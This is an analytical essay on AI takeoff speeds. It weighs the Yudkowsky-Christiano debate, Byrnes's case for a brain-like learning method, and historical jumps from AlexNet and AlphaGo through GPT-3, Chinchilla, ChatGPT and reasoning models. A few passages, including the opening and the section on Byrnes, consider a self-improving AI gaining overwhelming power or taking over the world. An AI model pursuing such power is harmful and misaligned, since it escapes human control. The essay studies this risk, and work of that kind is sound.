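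How fast rivals can copy an idea determines whether one group gains a lead or the whole field advances together. Yudkowsky cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose accuracy shocked specialists in late 2020. He attributes that accuracy to many ideas that only DeepMind knew how to combine. But academic researchers learned the outline of DeepMind's approach from a conference talk, and by the following July they had published RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate. An eight-month lead is valuable to a company. It might also be enough to take over the world if an AI could rapidly improve itself during those months, but then the advantage would come mostly from the self-improvement.

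### Whether intelligence has a simple core

All of these conditions except slow copying are easier to meet if intelligence has a simple core, a compact mechanism that makes a system good at almost everything once it is in place. Yudkowsky expects the decisive AI to be the first to reach "the real core of generality". Christiano told him that this was the real disagreement and that he didn't believe it at all.

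Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection can have added only so many genes since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, yet humans can build nuclear plants and chimpanzees can't do a tenth of the job. He concludes that some small changes to a mind's design hugely increase what it can do. In "Takeoff speeds", Christiano had replied that natural selection wasn't optimizing chimpanzees for usefulness. Abilities can change very quickly when nothing is optimizing for them, whereas AI companies are working directly on usefulness. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that AI might be different, and that it gave no reason to expect smooth progress.

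They also disagree about what changed in the brain. Christiano thinks the main difference between chimpanzees and humans is brain size, along with more of the changes already under way in primates. By his rough extrapolation, shrinking a human brain to the size of a chimpanzee's would lower intelligence by about four standard deviations, to an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky doubted that the comparison was fair, since many people with an IQ of 40 have damaged brains. He also pointed out that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, so size alone can't be enough. Cotra answered that elephants' brains have fewer synapses, the connections between nerve cells.

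The evidence for a sudden late change is weaker than it first appears. When Cotra pressed him, Yudkowsky said he was more confident that early humans had better mental machinery than dinosaurs, and less confident that a large further change came after chimpanzees. An advantage that primates built up over tens of millions of years fits Christiano's account, in which the big ideas come early, while the systems are still weak, and a long period of scaling up and small adjustments follows.

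Cotra suggested stating the disagreement more exactly by asking how long a given AI would take to improve itself explosively without human help. For the systems of 2021, the answer might be never. Yudkowsky expects the answer to change from never to a fairly short time, while Christiano expects it to change to a very long time and then fall steadily. Christiano guessed that it would halve about once a year.

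At that rate, going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, or 13 years. The AI that needs two years would have finished long before anyone built the one that needs two hours. For the fast one to finish first, the time has to fall from more than two years to two hours in less than two years. Both men agreed that the slower system would exist before the faster one, but they disagreed about whether it would exist early enough to matter.

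Yudkowsky would count it in his favor if, before the end, systems like GPT stopped improving with size and needed a new design to get much further. He would take that as a sign that humans differ in kind from their ancestors. Christiano thought the test was too easy if any design change counted, since OpenAI had already made small changes between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yudkowsky said he meant larger innovations, but he didn't want to explain which ones would qualify, in case that helped someone make them.

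### Byrnes's case for an undiscovered method

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, set out a detailed version of the simple-core view in 2025. He thinks language models get their power almost entirely from imitating human writing, and that this approach has a natural limit. He believes they will never be able to found a company and bring it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help. He thinks another kind of AI will be able to do this, and expects it to arrive in roughly 5 to 25 years.

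Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of around 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one general learning method. The brain's design fits into a genome of about 25,000 genes that also describes the rest of the body. People later invented farming and rockets with the same brain design that had evolved in Africa. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

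He estimates that the new method could reach human level with a thousandth of the computing power that companies used to train language models in 2022. His reference is GPT-4, which needed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new method would need about 2 × 10²². One of his critics put the price of 3 × 10²³ operations at roughly $200,000 in 2025. If both estimates are right, the training run would cost about $13,000.

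A gain that large would avoid the problem of small trials, because almost any laboratory could afford the full run. Byrnes thinks the step from the first impressive result to superintelligence might take zero to 30 person-years of work, and at most about two calendar years. Because a brain-like system has to learn from scratch, without the human knowledge that a language model can draw on from the start, he expects most of the difficulty to come before the method seems relevant to AGI.

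Byrnes responds to the objection that somebody would already have found such a method by conceding that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare when the possible profit is extreme. He lists a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat, which attracted wide attention in 2025. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved mathematics problem with a $1 million prize. Mathematicians haven't neglected it, but its solution could still turn out to be short.

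Suitcases and baseball bats show that people can miss a simple improvement for decades, but rivals easily copied both improvements and nobody pulled far ahead. The Riemann hypothesis is a better comparison, though it changes the argument. Byrnes says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. If so, they have failed to find the method because it is hard, not because they overlooked it. His case therefore supports a sudden jump but gives little support to civilizational inadequacy. Neglect matters mainly later, because he expects a new method to struggle for attention and money until it can do something that language models can't.

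One critic thought the stronger objection was that incomplete versions of the method would come first. The first version might need a thousand times as much computing power as the mature one. In that case, a company with a huge data center could run it long before anyone could run the method on a gaming computer, and others would have advance warning.

Byrnes replies that progress would be smooth only if some obstacle remained after the method first impressed people and took years to remove. He can't think of one. Christiano had described a possible candidate in 2021, when he said that language models stop working as their builders add layers unless the builders also fix certain details, and that some severe problems appear only at large scale. A brain-like method might have such problems too, though there is no way to know how many or how long they would take to solve.

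Other critics question the biology. One noted that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses. If each corresponds very roughly to one adjustable number in an AI model, storing them takes 100 trillion bytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. Another argued that AI already works much as the cortex does. Several different network designs now perform about equally well, which suggested to this critic that most progress comes from size. Somebody replied that the designs may also all be held back by the same limit.

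The estimate of computing power is the most doubtful part of Byrnes's case. The brain is proof that a general learner can run on about 20 watts, but not that a computer can imitate it with little computing power, or that researchers will understand it soon. One reader found the general claims uncontroversial but complained that the important one, about a sudden discovery by a small group that few people are watching, rested only on intuition.

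Byrnes still held this view in July 2026, when he added a note about the steady improvement of language models. Many people say these models have become far more efficient through a long series of small discoveries. He thinks this is somewhat misleading, and that where it is true, it is because the models depend on data and computing power in a way that a brain-like system wouldn't. If he is right, the steady improvement of language models is little evidence of what would follow them, and it doesn't support his view either.

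### Neglect causes delay as well

A field that neglects the right idea will probably find it late. Cotra paraphrased Yudkowsky as saying that if the AI market were efficient and everyone were investigating the right lines of research, progress might be smooth, but AGI would also have come much sooner. Yudkowsky replied that he could imagine writing this to argue on somebody else's terms, but would never think that way himself. Still, the point about timing seems to follow from his own views.

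In a simple model, greater neglect of an idea delays its discovery and lengthens the finder's lead, provided that nobody can copy it. Suppose ten groups could find the idea, each with an independent 10 percent chance per year. The average wait until one of them finds it is about a year and a half, and the chance that the other nine all fail to find it during the next year is about 39 percent. If each group's chance is only 1 percent per year, the average wait rises to more than ten years, and the finder has a 91 percent chance of being alone for the next year.

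The delay could also make the jump larger, because available computing power keeps growing in the meantime. If the largest training runs use four times as much computing power each year, they grow about a thousandfold in five years. An idea that would have produced a modest system at the start of that period might produce a very powerful one at the end, if the method can use the extra computing power.

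But the failings that cause people to miss an idea persist after somebody has it. Managers who dismissed it may refuse to pay for a large trial, and customers may take years to adopt the result. In Yudkowsky's example, one group spends $1 billion before anyone else spends $100 million. That requires the rest of the industry to overlook the idea while at least one very rich backer believes in it. This can happen, especially with a determined founder, but general incompetence would more often leave the idea with a small group that can't raise the money.

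If the core of intelligence is simple, it would also be easy to copy, because an employee could explain it to a competitor in an afternoon. Byrnes accepts this, and expects that tens of thousands of people or groups would be able to train such a system once they knew how. He still thinks the first such system could gain overwhelming power, because it would improve and spread so quickly. His scenario depends heavily on that speed, and doesn't require a company to keep the secret for long.

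### How regulation removes a test

Yudkowsky's view of institutions also leads him to expect that regulation will keep weaker AI from showing up in measured economic output. He thinks the economy rewards cleverness only when there is enough of it to get around the bureaucracy. On this view, a slightly better version of e-gold, an early digital currency that fell foul of US law, would have been no use to anyone, and somebody had to invent Bitcoin instead. In 2021 he said that self-driving cars that could handle 99 percent of situations were almost worthless, although they would work well in new cities built for them, if anyone were allowed to build them.

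Christiano expected early growth to come from factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment and computer chips, and doubted that every country would forbid it. Yudkowsky replied that regulators throughout the developed world make the same mistakes, and that every developed country rejects open borders. A week later, in the discussion by Christiano and colleagues, Christiano said that housing and medicine were the wrong industries to look at. Cotra added that Google was already using AI to share out work among its chips, and that nobody had stopped it. Yudkowsky thought that coding assistants could matter much more to the economy than Google's chip scheduling, but he guessed that even ten times as many programmers wouldn't raise world output much.

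If regulation does hold weaker systems back, Christiano's argument about making half the money six months earlier is much less convincing. A company can't profit from a system it isn't allowed to sell, so it has less reason to build one early. Yudkowsky's views about regulation and secrets are therefore consistent, and if either is right, a sudden advance is more likely.

Together, however, these arguments make Yudkowsky's position hard to test. Christiano noticed this near the end of their first conversation. Earning a lot of money was the only general way they had to show that an advance mattered to people, and Yudkowsky didn't expect a hidden breakthrough to show up in earnings first. He did say that AI common enough to produce 10 percent economic growth in a year would look like the beginning of what Christiano had predicted. But if growth stays ordinary, the cause could be secrets, regulation,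 slow adoption, or AI that isn't very useful yet.

There are still some ways to test Yudkowsky's view. He said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated use of AI, such as coding assistants. Researchers can also measure how well a system plays a game or translates a sentence before anyone approves it for sale. If important methods have repeatedly come from neglected areas of AI and put such measures years ahead of their trends, that would support Yudkowsky's view regardless of economic output.

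## New methods that surprised the field: neural networks, Go and the transformer

Between 2012 and 2021, several methods surprised AI researchers by doing much better than anything before them. For each case, it matters whether the idea had been available earlier, why people had ignored it, how far the result departed from the trend, and how long the method's developer kept the lead.

### AlexNet

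In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, where programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories by the object shown. A program got five guesses for each photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

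The winners of the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011 had error rates of 28.2 and 25.8 percent, an improvement of 2.4 points in a year. In 2012, AlexNet improved on the 2011 winner by 10.5 points. At the earlier rate, that was 4.4 years of progress in one year, which put AlexNet a little over three years ahead of trend. If progress is measured by proportional reductions in error instead, it was about five years ahead. Two earlier contests are hardly enough to establish a trend, but AI Impacts also looked at these results and found no jump as large as ten years.

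The main ideas were old. Researchers had popularized the standard way of training neural networks in 1986, and by 1989 LeCun was reading handwritten digits with the type of network behind AlexNet. But in the 2000s most machine-learning researchers preferred other methods, which were easier to analyze and often worked better on the small datasets of the time. Computer vision specialists mostly hand-designed the features their programs looked for. Hinton, LeCun and a few others kept working on neural networks, partly with money from a Canadian research institute.

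AlexNet also depended on two fairly new resources. The ImageNet collection gave the network 1.2 million labeled photographs to learn from. Graphics processors, chips made for video games, could do many simple calculations at once, but researchers could program them conveniently only from about 2007. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two consumer graphics cards in five or six days, so hundreds of laboratories could have afforded the attempt. The field overlooked this opportunity for perhaps three years, though it had disliked neural networks for much longer.

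In 2011 a Swiss group had already used graphics processors to train similar networks and won a contest in recognizing traffic signs, with fewer errors than the human volunteers made. Speech researchers at Microsoft, Google and IBM were also adopting neural networks. After the 2012 result, nearly everyone else in computer vision followed. Most of the leading entries in the 2013 competition were networks of the same kind, and the winner had an error rate below 12 percent.

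The lead therefore lasted about a year. Google bought the three researchers' new company in early 2013, reportedly for $44 million, a tiny share of what the method has since been worth. Progress then became steadier. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

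### AlphaGo and its successors

Computer Go seemed a good example of gradual progress. A 2013 survey by Katja Grace covered algorithms for chess, Go and several kinds of mathematical problem. Hernandez and Brown quote its conclusion that improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth over a period of years. Grace also warned that the estimates required a lot of judgment.

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap. In January 2016 Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, still expected to win his own match that March 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1. Yudkowsky says that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, got it wrong too.

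Yudkowsky had said that the AlphaGo result announced in January was at least ten years ahead of the trend, and a sign that simple neural methods were starting to capture something basic about human intelligence. When he brought AlphaGo up again in September 2021, Christiano answered that one expert's bad forecast shouldn't count for much, and tried to work out what the trend had been.

Go players measure differences in skill by handicap stones, the extra stones the weaker player places before the game starts. Christiano estimated that programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and that the best program of 2012 was a strong amateur. DeepMind estimated that the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones better, with one of those stones gained by using more computing power during play. The best humans were another one or two stones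 ahead. By these estimates, programs improving at the old rate would have matched Lee Sedol between about 2017 and 2019, so AlphaGo's match against him came only slightly early.

The larger departure came in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, without human games. Christiano first thought it was about eight stones better than AlphaGo and perhaps six years ahead of trend. (He called it AlphaZero, the name of the version that DeepMind extended to chess and shogi later in 2017.)

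Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a measure of progress in Go. He asked how progress in computer chess would look if measured in pawn handicaps, and whether a stone means the same thing among professionals as among amateurs. The obvious measure was Elo, a rating system in which a player with a 200-point advantage can expect to score about 76 percent. He worried that somebody had searched the past for a measure that made AlphaGo's result seem predictable. Christiano replied that he was using a stone to mean a fixed difference in Elo, and that his graph of the trend dated from 2014, before anyone had heard of AlphaGo.

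He then repeated the calculation in Elo. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year, and DeepMind put the new program about 3,200 points above the 2012 one. At the old rate, that was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. At least two of those years came from more powerful hardware during play, and he thought that games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences at the top. He first reduced the figure to between seven and nine years, but his final best guess was about ten. He granted that this was much higher than his earlier estimate, so Yudkowsky was right that the choice of measure mattered.

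Christiano didn't regard the result as a problem for his view, since so little money had gone into Go programs before. Hobbyists and small academic groups had written most of them, and even the first AlphaGo took much more engineering than any earlier program. He also thought the method was nearly the most straightforward way to add neural networks to existing Go programs. Two research groups had shown in 2014 that a neural network could predict strong players' moves quite well, and Facebook was building its own Go program when DeepMind announced AlphaGo.

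Rivals took one to two years to catch up. By early 2017, a program from the Chinese company Tencent was beating top professionals online. In May 2018, Facebook released a free program that copied DeepMind's approach and won all 14 of its games against leading professionals.

### The transformer

Before 2017 most neural networks for language were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time while updating a summary of what came before. The most popular type was the LSTM (long short-term memory). In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, which compares all the words in a passage with one another directly. This comparison, called attention, lets a graphics processor work on the whole passage at once during training.

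Attention was three years old when "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, and many translation systems already combined it with LSTMs. The paper's new idea was to remove the recurrence. The transformer is therefore a poor example of an idea that a whole field had dismissed. Google, which probably cared more about machine translation than any other company, developed it and published it immediately. OpenAI used it for its first GPT model within a year, and most of the field soon adopted it.

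It is harder to say how much better the transformer was. Christiano at first refused to count it as a large jump because "the quantitative effect size isn't that big". In a later session Yudkowsky asked whether it had been worth more than a fourfold increase in computing power. Christiano checked the original paper and found that it was worth a roughly 100-fold increase for English-to-German translation and a 10-fold increase for English-to-French. He accepted this as evidence against his view, though he said it was one case among very many. A reader later went through the same results and got estimates ranging from no gain to more than 300-fold, depending on the method of calculation.

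Another reader thought these comparisons missed the point, because LSTMs and transformers respond differently to size. Almost nobody had trained an LSTM with more than 100 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, since larger ones improved too little to be worth it. Without the transformer, he argued, OpenAI might have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, gotten disappointing results, and given up on larger models.

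Christiano thought this was a bad guess about what would have happened, because researchers already had the attention mechanism and would have tried other things. He also thought the example was too small to support the case for a sudden takeoff. That would require researchers to be using vast amounts of computing power on AGI with methods that had stopped improving long before, so that a better method could use all of it at once. But LSTMs stalled when the largest training runs were still cheap.

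### A few large gains or many small ones

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the claim about size. They trained LSTMs and transformers with up to 29 million parameters and measured how well each predicted text. Some error is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable. The rest fell with computing power C according to

excess error = A × C^(−α),

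where A is a constant and a larger α means faster improvement. They found an α of 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. If a transformer gets ten times as much computing power, an LSTM therefore needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times as much, to keep up with it. The transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase.

By one estimate, the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as a plain LSTM at the scale of 2017. If methods otherwise triple in efficiency each year, that is worth about four years of progress. The estimate probably overstates what the 2017 paper added, because the LSTM was of a type available in 2012, without attention.

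They then estimated that efficiency rose by a total of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023 for a model of 2023 size, which is roughly 352 × 3.7 × 2.6. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for the 352. Because these gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them by their logarithms, which gives the switch 72 percent of the total. All the smaller changes to network design and training that they counted come to only 2.6-fold.

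The remaining 3.7-fold gain, worth a little over a year at the tripling rate, came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra computing power on larger models and relatively little on more training data. In 2022 DeepMind showed that the two should grow at about the same rate. It isn't clear how many developers followed the 2020 advice, but those who did wasted a good deal of computing power for two years. This is a fair example of an improvement that some of the world's best-funded laboratories could have found but overlooked.

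If these figures are right, language models have improved mainly through one large discovery, which fits Yudkowsky's view of innovation better than Shulman's view that value is spread thinly over many ideas. But much of the gain appeared only as companies built larger models, so it looked like a steady trend. Gundlach and colleagues show how misleading such trends can be with a series of ever larger transformers that all share one further improvement. The models' efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

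Their work also somewhat supports the worry that a good idea could stay hidden because it helps only at large scale. The transformer, however, helped at small scale too. It was already about eight times as efficient as an LSTM at a level of performance that very small models can reach.

The estimates are fragile because they extrapolate from experiments that used at most about 10^18 operations to 2023 models that used about 10^22. Changing the gap between the two slopes by 25 percent moves the total gain from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold, though the transformer and the 2022 correction still account for most of it. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, discusses an earlier version of the work. It calls the argument about scale plausible but the extrapolation heroic, and suggests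 that much of the progress came from better training data instead.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better training recipes. They trained small models, pairing public recipes from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from different years. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. These are averages of about 1.5-fold and 1.2-fold a year, with no single step comparable to the transformer. But their oldest recipe is GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the result can't show how much the switch to transformers contributed. They also think careful data selection may matter less for large models.

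*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy in predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. None of that gain can come from replacing LSTMs, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. If that estimate is right, later improvements have been worth far more than 2.6-fold or 3.7-fold, at least for matching GPT-2. The transformer was probably the largest single gain in language modeling since 2012, but it may not have been worth more than all the others combined.

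### AlphaFold 2 and EfficientZero

Yudkowsky and Christiano both considered AlphaFold 2 a large jump. On the hardest proteins in a contest held every two years, the best score was around 40 out of 100 in 2016 and about 60 in 2018, when DeepMind entered its first version. AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. Christiano thought the improvement was probably even larger than the transformer's, and he called it evidence against his view, though not strong evidence. He expected DeepMind had put much more labor into the problem than the other entrants.

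Yudkowsky mostly agreed about the labor. He guessed that DeepMind had used about 20 deep-learning researchers and that no earlier team had used more than three. But he thought that even with a thousand times as much computing power, the earlier teams wouldn't have come close without DeepMind's ideas.

EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play, appeared a few weeks after the first conversations. Its typical score was nearly three times the previous best. Yudkowsky said that this result, if true, straightforwardly falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. EfficientZero built on DeepMind's MuZero, which learns to predict how a game will develop. One important change was to compare the predicted next state of the game with the actual one. Another participant, Beth Barnes, found this so obvious that she couldn't see why DeepMind hadn't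 done it, and said people had been discussing it around 2018.

One outside estimate was that MuZero would have needed about four times as much play to do as well. Christiano answered that results on this test had already improved about fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain wasn't astonishing. A small academic group had held the record before, and MuZero had never been the best program at learning from so little play. Christiano doubted that DeepMind had tried very hard, since the test had almost no economic value. Yudkowsky replied that it wouldn't surprise him if the work that leads to AGI turns out to be just as neglected.

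### Where effort was thin

Christiano's rule is that a group can make an enormous improvement if it is large compared with everyone who worked on the problem before. Go and protein folding fit this rule well. EfficientZero fits too, although the gain was smaller.

DeepMind also applied almost the same method to chess, on which programmers had worked intensively for decades. In Go, the first AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against other programs, a lead of more than 1,000 Elo points. In chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, a lead of only about 50 points. Earlier work on chess had evidently left much less to gain. The comparison is imperfect because strong chess players draw so often that ratings bunch together at the top, and because chess suits conventional search better than Go does.

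The other two cases are more awkward for Christiano. Few people were training large neural networks in 2012, but many were trying to make computers recognize objects. He counts everyone working on the same task as one field, so by his definition AlexNet was a neglected technique that suddenly won in a fairly busy field. Machine translation was even busier when the transformer appeared in 2017. He thought the transformer was a much smaller advance than AlexNet, as his view predicts. But by the rough figures above, each was worth around four years, and the two measures are too different to show whether jumps were shrinking.

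Anyone can also explain a jump afterwards by saying that too few people had been working on the problem. Before AlphaGo, nobody had published a count of the people and money behind computer Go and used it to predict a jump. The cases here are famous because they surprised people, so they leave out the neglected problems on which a new team made only ordinary progress. To test Christiano's rule properly, researchers would have to rank many problems by effort in advance and then see where the jumps occur.

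Even if the rule is right, accepting it means partly conceding Yudkowsky's point, because AI researchers did leave valuable ideas untried, including some cheap ones. Christiano ranked EfficientZero's area of AI as the least crowded, followed by language modeling in 2016 and computer vision in 2014. He expected anything close to transformative AI to come from a field far more crowded than language modeling or computer vision was in 2021. Past jumps in fields with little investment can't confirm that forecast.

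The record gives less support to the idea of one group pulling far ahead. AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of the old trend, but anyone could download a comparable program seven months after DeepMind described it. AlexNet's lead lasted about a year, and AlphaFold 2's about eight months. In each case the developers explained their method publicly, and competitors copied it far faster than they would have discovered it. Frontier developers now publish much less about their methods, so a future lead could last longer.

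## Known methods left unused: scaling, chat products and reasoning models

Before AlexNet and AlphaGo, most researchers either doubted neural networks or hadn't tried them on those problems. Delays are harder to excuse for several of the most valuable advances since 2020, which used published methods that the largest technology companies could easily have paid for.

### GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a transformer trained to predict text from the internet. It had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2 the year before and ten times as many as Microsoft's Turing-NLG, the largest similar model until then. GPT-3's design was essentially two years old, but the model could often do a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training.

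The writer Gwern Branwen put the cost of GPT-3's training run at about $5 million in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he began that month. By OpenAI's estimate, the run took only about twice as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Google's parent company owns DeepMind, which trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go, so it had already funded a run about half the size of GPT-3's. It spent about $27.6 billion on research and development in 2020, more than 5,000 times Branwen's figure. Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon could have afforded the run too.

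There was also some evidence that scaling would work. Researchers at Baidu had reported in 2017 that errors fall predictably as models and datasets grow, and OpenAI published similar results for language models in January 2020. Branwen had read these papers but still expected the gains to tail off by 100 billion parameters. He knew of nobody who had made numerical predictions of what GPT-3 would be able to do.

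Branwen thinks richer organizations held back because they didn't believe in scaling. In his account, Google Brain was too practical and focused on the short term, while DeepMind thought AGI required finding the right algorithms and reproducing a mammal's brain module by module. OpenAI couldn't have beaten DeepMind at that, so it had little to lose by betting that large, simple networks become intelligent if they get enough data and computing power. Branwen calls this claim "an important truth which is a secret". That is close to Thiel's sense of a secret, even though OpenAI had published much of the evidence.

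In October 2020 Branwen noted that, five months after GPT-3 was announced, nobody else had come near its size. He doubted that DeepMind had the vision to try, and thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. But DeepMind finished training Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, that December and didn't tell the public for another year. An outsider in 2020 would have concluded that GPT-3's lead was much longer than it was.

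A rival explanation is that going first didn't seem worth the money. Nobody had a profitable product that needed such a model, and a large company could let OpenAI find out whether scaling worked and then copy it. Suppose a company thought scaling had a 20 percent chance of paying off, a serious program cost $100 million, and being first would bring in an extra $200 million if scaling worked. The expected benefit of going first would be $40 million, so the company would do better to wait, and if every company reasoned this way, nobody would start.

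DeepMind's quick response fits low expected returns better than Branwen's explanation, since a firm philosophical objection to scaling would probably have lasted longer than a few months. But the calculation assumes that the company sees no chance of a much larger payoff. Under the p × s × V condition, even a 1 percent chance of keeping 1 percent of a trillion dollars would have justified spending up to $100 million. Low expected returns therefore explain the delay only if the richer companies also had very little faith in the method, much as Branwen claims.

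### Too little data

Many of the companies that did scale up made the expensive mistake that OpenAI had recommended in 2020, which was to favor larger models over more training data. Developers measure the data in tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about

C = 6 × N × D

operations. For a tenfold increase in C, OpenAI had advised a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that both should grow about 3.2-fold. The difference builds up quickly. If computing power grows a thousandfold, the earlier advice calls for a model 166 times as large and about six times as much data, whereas the corrected advice makes each about 32 times as large.

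GPT-3, Gopher and Jurassic-1 were all trained on 300 billion tokens, despite ranging in size from 175 to 280 billion parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher at one to two tokens per parameter, compared with an optimum of about 20. To test their finding, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with the same amount of computing power but more than four times as much data. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tests, and it took much less computing power to run.

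Hoffmann and colleagues described a model's prediction error, L, as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the unavoidable error, the second term comes from limited size, and the third comes from limited data. With the constants they estimated, Gopher's avoidable error was about 0.05 from limited size and 0.25 from limited data. Chinchilla's was 0.08 and 0.16. By the same formula, a well-proportioned model could have matched Gopher with roughly a quarter of its computing power.

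Hoffmann and colleagues partly blamed the way OpenAI had tested shorter training runs. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model as training ends, which improves the final result. OpenAI had judged short runs from longer ones partway through, before the adjustments had become small, so the results looked worse than they should have. Later researchers, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, put more of the blame on the small size of OpenAI's models and on leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary. The two ways of dividing the budget were about equally efficient at the sizes OpenAI tested and differed in efficiency only in larger models, so checking the advice at small scale would have revealed little.

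The error lasted from January 2020 to March 2022. It's a good example of several backers acting like one, because a mistake in a single influential paper affected competing laboratories. But one of those laboratories found the mistake and published the correction. Meta followed the correction in February 2023 with its LLaMA models, the largest of which had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

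Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimizing error on a fixed training budget. A company that expects many customers may prefer to train a smaller model on far more data, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. By that standard, the models of 2020 and 2021 were even more wasteful.

### Google and ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It described one called Meena in January 2020 and demonstrated a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. Two of the researchers behind them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to let the public use the technology, but managers refused. The two researchers left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI. Shazeer, who had also helped invent the transformer, later said that large companies saw too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun. By the time ChatGPT appeared, Google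 had let the public use LaMDA only in a small trial limited to narrow tasks.

Google's leaders have given much the same reason. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI chief Jeff Dean told employees that Google had similar technology, but that wrong answers could damage its reputation more than a startup's. Pichai said in 2025 that Google's chatbot still had too many problems in 2022, and that Google would probably have released one some months later anyway. Co-founder Sergey Brin was more critical, saying that Google had invested too little after publishing the transformer and had been too scared to show people chatbots because they say dumb things.

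These accounts may be too flattering, since concern for accuracy sounds better than concern for profits. Google's search business earned about $162 billion in 2022, and nobody knew whether a chatbot could show as many advertisements. The Google leaders didn't give this risk to profits as a reason, but it fits Arrow's argument about monopolists.

But their fears were reasonable. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, and withdrew the public demo after three days because the model produced confident-sounding false statements. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's own chatbot, Bard, included an error about astronomy, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

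OpenAI didn't see the opportunity clearly either. It presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and the people who built it said afterwards that its popularity had surprised them. Developers had been able to pay for a nearly as capable model since earlier in 2022. Anthropic had also trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, by that summer, but held it back for more safety work. At least three companies could therefore have released a popular chatbot that year.

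Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, 16 weeks after ChatGPT's release, but took much longer to catch up in quality. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests, a Google model first took the overall lead on March 31, 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT's release. It took that long even though Google had more money, its own AI chips and the researchers who had invented the transformer.

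### Reasoning models

In January 2022 Google researchers reported that language models solve more problems when they write out the intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Google's largest model answered 18 percent of a set of school mathematics problems correctly when the examples in its prompt gave only the answers, and 57 percent when they also showed the working. The technique helped only very large models. Some users of GPT-3 had already noticed in 2020 that it did arithmetic better if they made it explain each step.

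OpenAI went further with o1, a model it previewed in September 2024. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o1 to produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. The model learned to notice mistakes and try another approach, and it did better with more time to reason. On a difficult American high school mathematics contest, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on average, compared with 12 percent for the earlier GPT-4o.

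OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning and published little about the training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and explained how it worked. For an experimental version, DeepSeek had its existing model attempt problems many times and rewarded it for correct final answers and a standard format. The model's score on the same contest rose from 16 to 71 percent. DeepSeek had also tried more elaborate methods, such as scoring each step, with little success.

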